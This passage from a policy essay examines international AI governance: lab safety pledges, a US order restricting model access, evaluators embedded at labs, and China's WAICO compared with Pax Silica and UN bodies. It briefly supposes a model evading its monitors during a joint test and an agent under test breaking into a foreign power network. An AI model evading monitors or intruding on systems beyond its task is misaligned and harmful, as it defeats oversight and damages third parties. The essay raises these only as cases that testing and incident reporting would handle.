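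Reputation probably mattered as well. A hospital or ministry in Europe may prefer a supplier that has made public promises to its government. Smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral benefit more, because they appeared on the same list as the leading American labs. Companies also get this benefit immediately, before they do most of the work of keeping the promises.

The most useful thing a lab could get from signing is assurance that its rivals will follow the same rules. Suppose a lab called Larkspur has four competitors, and signing would require a safety test that delays its next model by two months. Larkspur would gain $500 million in foreign sales and goodwill by signing, but lose $200 million in business for each competitor that did not delay as well. It would therefore come out ahead only if at least two competitors also delayed.

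| Competitors that also sign | Larkspur's loss from delay | Net result of signing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800 million | −$300 million |
| One | $600 million | −$100 million |
| Two | $400 million | +$100 million |
| All four | None | +$500 million |

A participation threshold works for companies as it does for states. Larkspur would not sign first if the pledge took effect immediately, but it could do so without risking a loss if the pledge took effect only when three labs had signed. The Paris Call has no such threshold, and two of the largest American AI developers are outside it.

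A pledge of this kind would need careful drafting, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. The labs would face less legal risk if a government set the test and each lab accepted it separately. Each lab would also need a way to verify that the others had run the test, which neither the Seoul nor the Paris summit provided.

### When the home government says no

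A lab's foreign commitments may count for little against an order from its own government. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to take them offline to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The Commerce Department used its powers over exports, as Lawfare explained in an October 2026 article on American model licensing. Anthropic said that the government's concern, a potential security issue, did not justify the order. The models returned on 1 July.

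Five days later, the G7 leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in France. Macron thought it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the models' dangers, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies might lose value if someone could turn off access to their models like a light. He said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

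Governments have done the same with medicines. The Serum Institute of India had willingly signed a contract to supply COVID-19 vaccines to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them. In March 2021, during a severe wave of infections, India held back exports because it needed the doses at home, and the institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until that November. A similar order could stop a manufacturer from fulfilling an influenza contract just when the WHO tried to use it.

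Some of a lab's promises are more exposed to this than others. Sending a model's weights to a foreign testing institute is an export, and American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The June order applied to foreign nationals, so as written it would have stopped a British government tester as well as an ordinary customer. An AI organisation should expect to lose this kind of access in a crisis, when it would want that access most.

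A lab can keep other promises without sending anything abroad, such as promises to publish test results, maintain a shutdown mechanism or not start a training run. The US government could still interfere, for instance by classifying the results, but it would have to deliberately act against a safety measure. An organisation that expects a superpower to stay out would be better off relying mainly on promises like these.

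The organisation's contract with Larkspur could also require the lab to report any government order that prevented it from meeting its commitments. Larkspur might not be free even to mention such an order, so the contract could call for a monthly statement that none existed. A missing statement would then serve as a warning. A determined government could forbid this warning too, and the organisation would then know no more than it does now.

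### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. This is probably the most promising development for an international body, although no such body arranged it. Anthropic compared the staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

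OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works on a subject agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements go well beyond the Paris Call's promise to support testing where appropriate. An evaluator who works inside a lab can see models that the public cannot, and may notice that a test was skipped or that staff disagreed about a result. Such information would let Larkspur trust a competitor's pledge.

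Anthropic's comparison with banking holds only in part. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. The labs chose their evaluators, wrote the terms and can presumably let the agreements lapse. The United States has similar control over the voluntary nuclear inspections, since it decides which sites to list. The evaluators also have a reason not to offend the lab, because if it withdrew its consent they would lose access that few others have.

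An AI organisation could correct some of this without sending its own inspectors. It could draw up a list of approved evaluators and a common set of questions, and member states could accept a report from an approved evaluator as evidence that a model met their standards. Larkspur would then have a commercial reason to keep its evaluators. The organisation could also pay the evaluators from a common fund, and ask Larkspur to agree to give six months' notice and a public reason before ending their access.

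Evaluators who are citizens of the lab's home country could more easily keep working there when the government restricts foreigners. They could publish their findings, or send the organisation a version without technical secrets. The organisation would have to trust people it had not chosen and could not replace. But it would learn far more than it could from outside, and the home government might object less to a domestic evaluator such as METR than to foreign officials.

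Britain is offering a government alternative. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2026 and offered companies the help of Britain's AI Security Institute in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Google had not signed the Paris Call, so this direct contact reached a lab that the declaration did not. The institute has more public authority than a non-profit, but an American export order would probably exclude its staff because they are foreigners.

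### Admitting Chinese institutes to the safety network

The evaluators in the American arrangements all work with American labs, so they provide no assurance about Chinese ones. Governments' testing institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders included the United States but not China.

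The Paris Call gives the network a role in making test methods and results comparable across countries. That would be easier if the network included people who test Chinese models. China has several suitable institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which joined others in the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. The network could invite one of them to a single testing exercise, much as CERN's experiments admit Chinese universities.

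These institutions would have limited independence from the Chinese government, which funds or supervises most of them and could tell them to withdraw. They could still make commitments that the government was not ready to make formally, and a failed exercise would embarrass a laboratory instead of the government.

The US government would be at least as large an obstacle. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the same trade blacklist as Zhipu, which limits the technology Americans may share with it. The United States might also object to including a Chinese institute in a network it helped to found. Working only with published methods and openly available models would avoid most of the legal difficulty.

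In a first exercise, each institute could run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare the results. If a Chinese institute found that the model tried to evade its monitors in 8% of trials and a British one found 2%, they could work out whether the difference came from the language, the instructions or the scoring, without either having to reveal a secret. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would have to wait, because the test questions could be useful to an attacker.

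The network's members can already download and test the models that Chinese labs release openly, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But members cannot see unreleased models or learn about accidents during training. A Chinese institute might be able to do both if a lab such as Zhipu gave it the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. The institute could then publish its conclusions in the network's standard format while the models stayed in China.

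## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and its rivals

The United States helped to found the network of testing institutes, which has no Chinese member. China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement, and the United States is not a member. Anyone who wants both superpowers in one organisation now has to recruit governments that have already joined other bodies.

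### Who has joined WAICO

The table combines the original signatories listed in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* with the eight later ones in CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
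| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

One more state has signed since, and on 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The late signers are called founding members just like the first 29, so they lost nothing by waiting. Officials in Kazakhstan had expected a bigger start. Their draft decision to sign put the number of participating states at up to 50, according to Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

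The 37 states in the table have about 40% of the world's people and a quarter of its GDP, although roughly two-thirds of that GDP is China's. None belongs to the OECD. Apart from China, the members most important to the chip industry are probably Malaysia and Vietnam, which package and test chips that others make.

### What the agreement promises

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO would harmonise technical standards, help different countries' systems work together and support open-source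 AI. Members would also run joint research and teaching. The Kazakh draft limits all of this to civilian AI.

These aims do not include a limit on what a lab may train, or inspectors to enforce one. WAICO's members therefore give up very little, which helps explain how China recruited 38 of them in a few months. It also means that China's membership puts no visible restraint on Chinese labs. Free riding is hardly an issue for WAICO, because its members take on no obligation that a country could avoid by staying out.

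The official summaries leave out how members vote, who pays and whether companies can take part, all of which a hesitant government would want to know. China's foreign ministry says more states are welcome to join but has not announced any conditions. The voting and funding rules will determine how far China controls WAICO. If members paid in proportion to GDP, China would owe about two-thirds of the budget, and if votes were weighted by contributions, as they were at first in Intelsat, it could decide most questions alone. With one vote per state, China would have one of 38 votes, though its influence would be greater than that because it is the host and probably the main funder.

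An organisation open to every sovereign state could admit the United States but probably not Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, so TSMC would remain outside.

WAICO is not fully running yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says both the agreement and the Russian decree take effect on 26 November. The date for the agreement may be a mistake. If so, WAICO could still lack the ratifications it needs to exist in law.

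### How WAICO compares with fourteen other bodies

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI bodies and documents. They read each one's founding text and recorded whom it admits. They also scored how strongly it emphasises certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into one number:

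orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A second scale runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to the whole world. A third gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows seven of the fifteen.

| Body or document | Who may enter | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
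| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI (a group of large emerging economies) | Club members | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
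| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines WAICO's open entry, lack of a values test and focus on development. The only precedent is a declaration China issued in 2023, which WAICO is supposed to turn into an institution. Western bodies mostly admit states that already share their commitments to democracy and human rights. UN bodies are open to all states, but they also base their work on human rights.

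The finding about entry is fairly solid, since anyone can check who may join. The orientation score is more doubtful, because it treats safety as the opposite of sovereignty and development. An organisation that gave all five principles the greatest possible weight would score 3 − 2 = +1, on the same side as China. Whether WAICO fills an "empty" corner also depends on where one draws the corner's edge, since UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and is only half a point below China's 2023 declaration.

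Guey and colleagues also consider the objection that they made the corner look empty by leaving out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with universal membership that works on the digital divide. They reply that the ITU is a technical agency and does not make general rules for AI. That is reasonable, but WAICO's known functions are also mostly technical.

They acknowledge the study's limits. Fifteen cases are a small part of a field of more than a hundred bodies, and they did not formally test whether other people would assign the same scores. They also compared China's statement of intent for WAICO with laws and treaties that governments had already negotiated. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Brazil, which, like China, is a founding member of WAICO. These affiliations don't justify dismissing the study, whose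 data are public, but it would be worth having someone elsewhere repeat the scoring.

The study also made three predictions that we can now begin to check. Guey and colleagues expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries that the Western bodies leave out, and it has. They expected no political condition for entry, and the official summaries mention none. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 member countries and the EU, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Three of WAICO's 37 known members (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to the partnership, compared with about nine if the 37 were a random selection of the world's states. Those three governments evidently see no contradiction in belonging to both.

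### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

The nearest US equivalent, Pax Silica, focuses on hardware. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres, and reduce the chain's dependence on China. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. The group issued a further declaration in November 2026.

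| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | China | United States |
| Main offer | Training, shared standards, open-source AI | A place in the chip and minerals supply chain |
| What a state needs to bring | Its signature and ratification | Something useful to the supply chain, and Washington's trust |
| Limits on frontier AI | None announced | None, since its subject is supply |

The two groups appeal to partly different countries. They compete most for countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kazakhstan, which fall between those with little to add to a chip supply chain, such as Lesotho, and those that do not need training in using AI, such as Japan.

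US officials reportedly drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. It is unclear whether they sent it, so the draft cannot be taken as settled American policy. Governments that hear of it may still become more careful about what they sign.

Kazakhstan has signed both the AI Opportunity Partnership and the WAICO agreement, a position the letter would put at risk. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the first in Washington in late June 2026, according to Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), and the second in Shanghai about three weeks later. In Profit.kz's *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), he explained the second signature by saying that states now compete for computing power, talent and data, and for a part in writing the international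 rules.

Kazakhstan is also planning a group of data centres that would draw up to one gigawatt, enough to run about 700,000 H100 chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. That is slightly more computing power than smugglers brought into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Huawei makes so few chips that China cannot easily spare that many, and American companies design most of the alternatives. But Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and can hardly treat their organisation as hostile, so it would lose something important whichever side it chose.

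### The UN's open forum

In August 2025 the United Nations set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members, including both superpowers. It also set up a scientific panel to advise members. The terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. Neither body can make binding rules.

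The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026. In its summary, *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. This could be quite valuable to a future treaty, because American and Chinese officials are unlikely to accept each other's account of what AI can do but might both accept one from an international group of scientists.

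The United States has opposed a larger UN role from the start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

American officials nevertheless attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. They argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Neither position leads directly to a safety treaty, but the United States was willing to argue its case in a forum whose panel it had voted against.

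António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has tried to keep the different efforts connected. He attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, a point that applies to China's group as much as to America's. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year.

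A year is very little time. Governments adopted the first climate treaty in 1992, four years after the UN's climate panel was founded, even though the United States supported the treaty and it set no binding numerical limits. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the plan. The General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, but its resolution would not bind the United States or its labs. Independent oversight is the hardest part of the plan, because it would require Washington to accept from the UN what it has rejected since 2025.

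### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can also deal with each other directly. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the governments were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump. In September they agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for reporting incidents.

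An incident channel could be useful without any agreement on what labs may build. Suppose an American lab is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers would see an attack from the United States. If Washington could explain within hours that it was an accident, and describe how to shut the agent out, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. The channel could also carry a warning that someone had stolen a dangerous model.

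The model for this is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It needed no organisation or inspectors. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China has refused such contact before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China turned down the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

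It is unclear how much of the September agreement is operating. Its value will depend on whether each side names an office that answers at any hour, whether the two agree on what counts as an incident, and whether each can get facts quickly from private companies. For the United States, the last may be the hardest. A lab that had just caused an international incident would want to speak to its lawyers before speaking to the government, and the government could pass on only what it knew.

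### One table or several

Rival groups may make universal membership harder. Each gives its members something they might lose by joining the other, and gives its leader an alternative to compromise. China can answer criticism of its labs by pointing to WAICO's 38 members. If American officials believe that WAICO exists to spread Chinese influence, they will also be suspicious of any larger body in which its members vote together. Guey and colleagues think the members may do so, and describe WAICO as a likely caucus for agreeing on positions to take in larger forums.

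The earlier example of ten states suggests that the groups themselves may matter less than whether they are exclusive. There, restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state 1, and each member of a club inflicts a loss of 0.6 on each outsider. Suppose the ten split into two clubs of five, both of which restrain their labs. Each state then has

10 − 3.5 − (5 × 0.6) = 3.5

compared with 6.5 in a single club. A state that changed sides would find itself in a club of six facing only four others, and would have 4.1. The next to follow would gain even more, so one club would grow until it included everyone.

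If the leader of each club threatens any member that leaves with a loss of 1, a state that changes sides gets only 3.1, so none does. The clubs stay divided, and every state is 3 worse off than it could be. Allowing double membership has the opposite effect, because a state in both clubs is an outsider to neither. It gets the full 6.5, and others will want the same. A letter forbidding countries to join both camps would therefore harm a future universal body more than the existence of WAICO or Pax Silica does.

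In the example, both clubs restrain their labs, but neither WAICO nor Pax Silica asks for any restraint. Merging the two now would produce a large organisation with no limits on frontier AI.

The more hopeful interpretation is that several overlapping bodies give each superpower an acceptable way to take part. The United States dislikes UN oversight but talks to China. China objects to clubs that admit countries based on their values, but it has joined the UN dialogue and founded a body without that condition. There are precedents for starting this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew largely out of drafts agreed by American and Soviet negotiators, and other states then changed parts of it and joined. Some countries belonged to both Intelsat and its Soviet rival, and the Soviet Union eventually joined Intelsat.

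WAICO could be useful to an organisation that China will not join. If it does harmonise technical standards, the two bodies could compare their tests and agree which are equivalent. A Chinese lab that passed a WAICO test, such as one for resistance to theft, could then sell in the other organisation's markets without its government joining a Western organisation. Members might accept a weaker standard because refusing would be costly, as happened with the American exemption from the minimum tax. They could guard against this by judging each test separately and requiring the raw results.

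On balance, the hopeful interpretation seems right about dialogue, since both superpowers now have places to discuss AI with each other and with everyone else. So far it seems wrong about restraint, because overlapping bodies also let a government choose the one that requires the least of it. China can cite WAICO and the United States can cite the September talks, but neither requires a lab to change what it is building.

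### What middle powers gain and risk

A middle power that joins WAICO can expect modest benefits, such as training, contacts and a part in setting technical standards, and gives up little in return. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build their AI skills. Chinese open-weight models also offer security that American services lack, because a ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it after a cut-off like the one Washington ordered in June 2026. The ministry would still depend on China for new versions and would have to check the model for hidden flaws.

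Pax Silica offers a secure place in the trade in advanced chips, which WAICO cannot easily supply. It also offers Japan and South Korea, which already sell essential goods in the chip supply chain, a say in how Washington manages that chain. The main risk is Chinese retaliation, since a country that made its chip industry part of an openly American group would be an obvious target if China restricted rare earths again.

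WAICO and Pax Silica could also make it harder for other governments to restrain the superpowers. The proposed middle-power treaty needs signatories with a fifth of the world's population. If India doesn't sign, four large countries could supply those people, but three of them (Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil) are founding members of WAICO. India is in Pax Silica, as are Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, which would supply much of the money. If either superpower barred members of its group from joining others, it could prevent the treaty coalition from forming.

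Middle powers can address this while the rules are still unsettled. Before they ratify, WAICO's founding members could insist that members remain free to join any other AI body, and Pax Silica's members could ask Washington for the same assurance. A single government would be easy to refuse, but Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan would have a better chance together, because China needs them if WAICO is to look like more than a group of its close partners.
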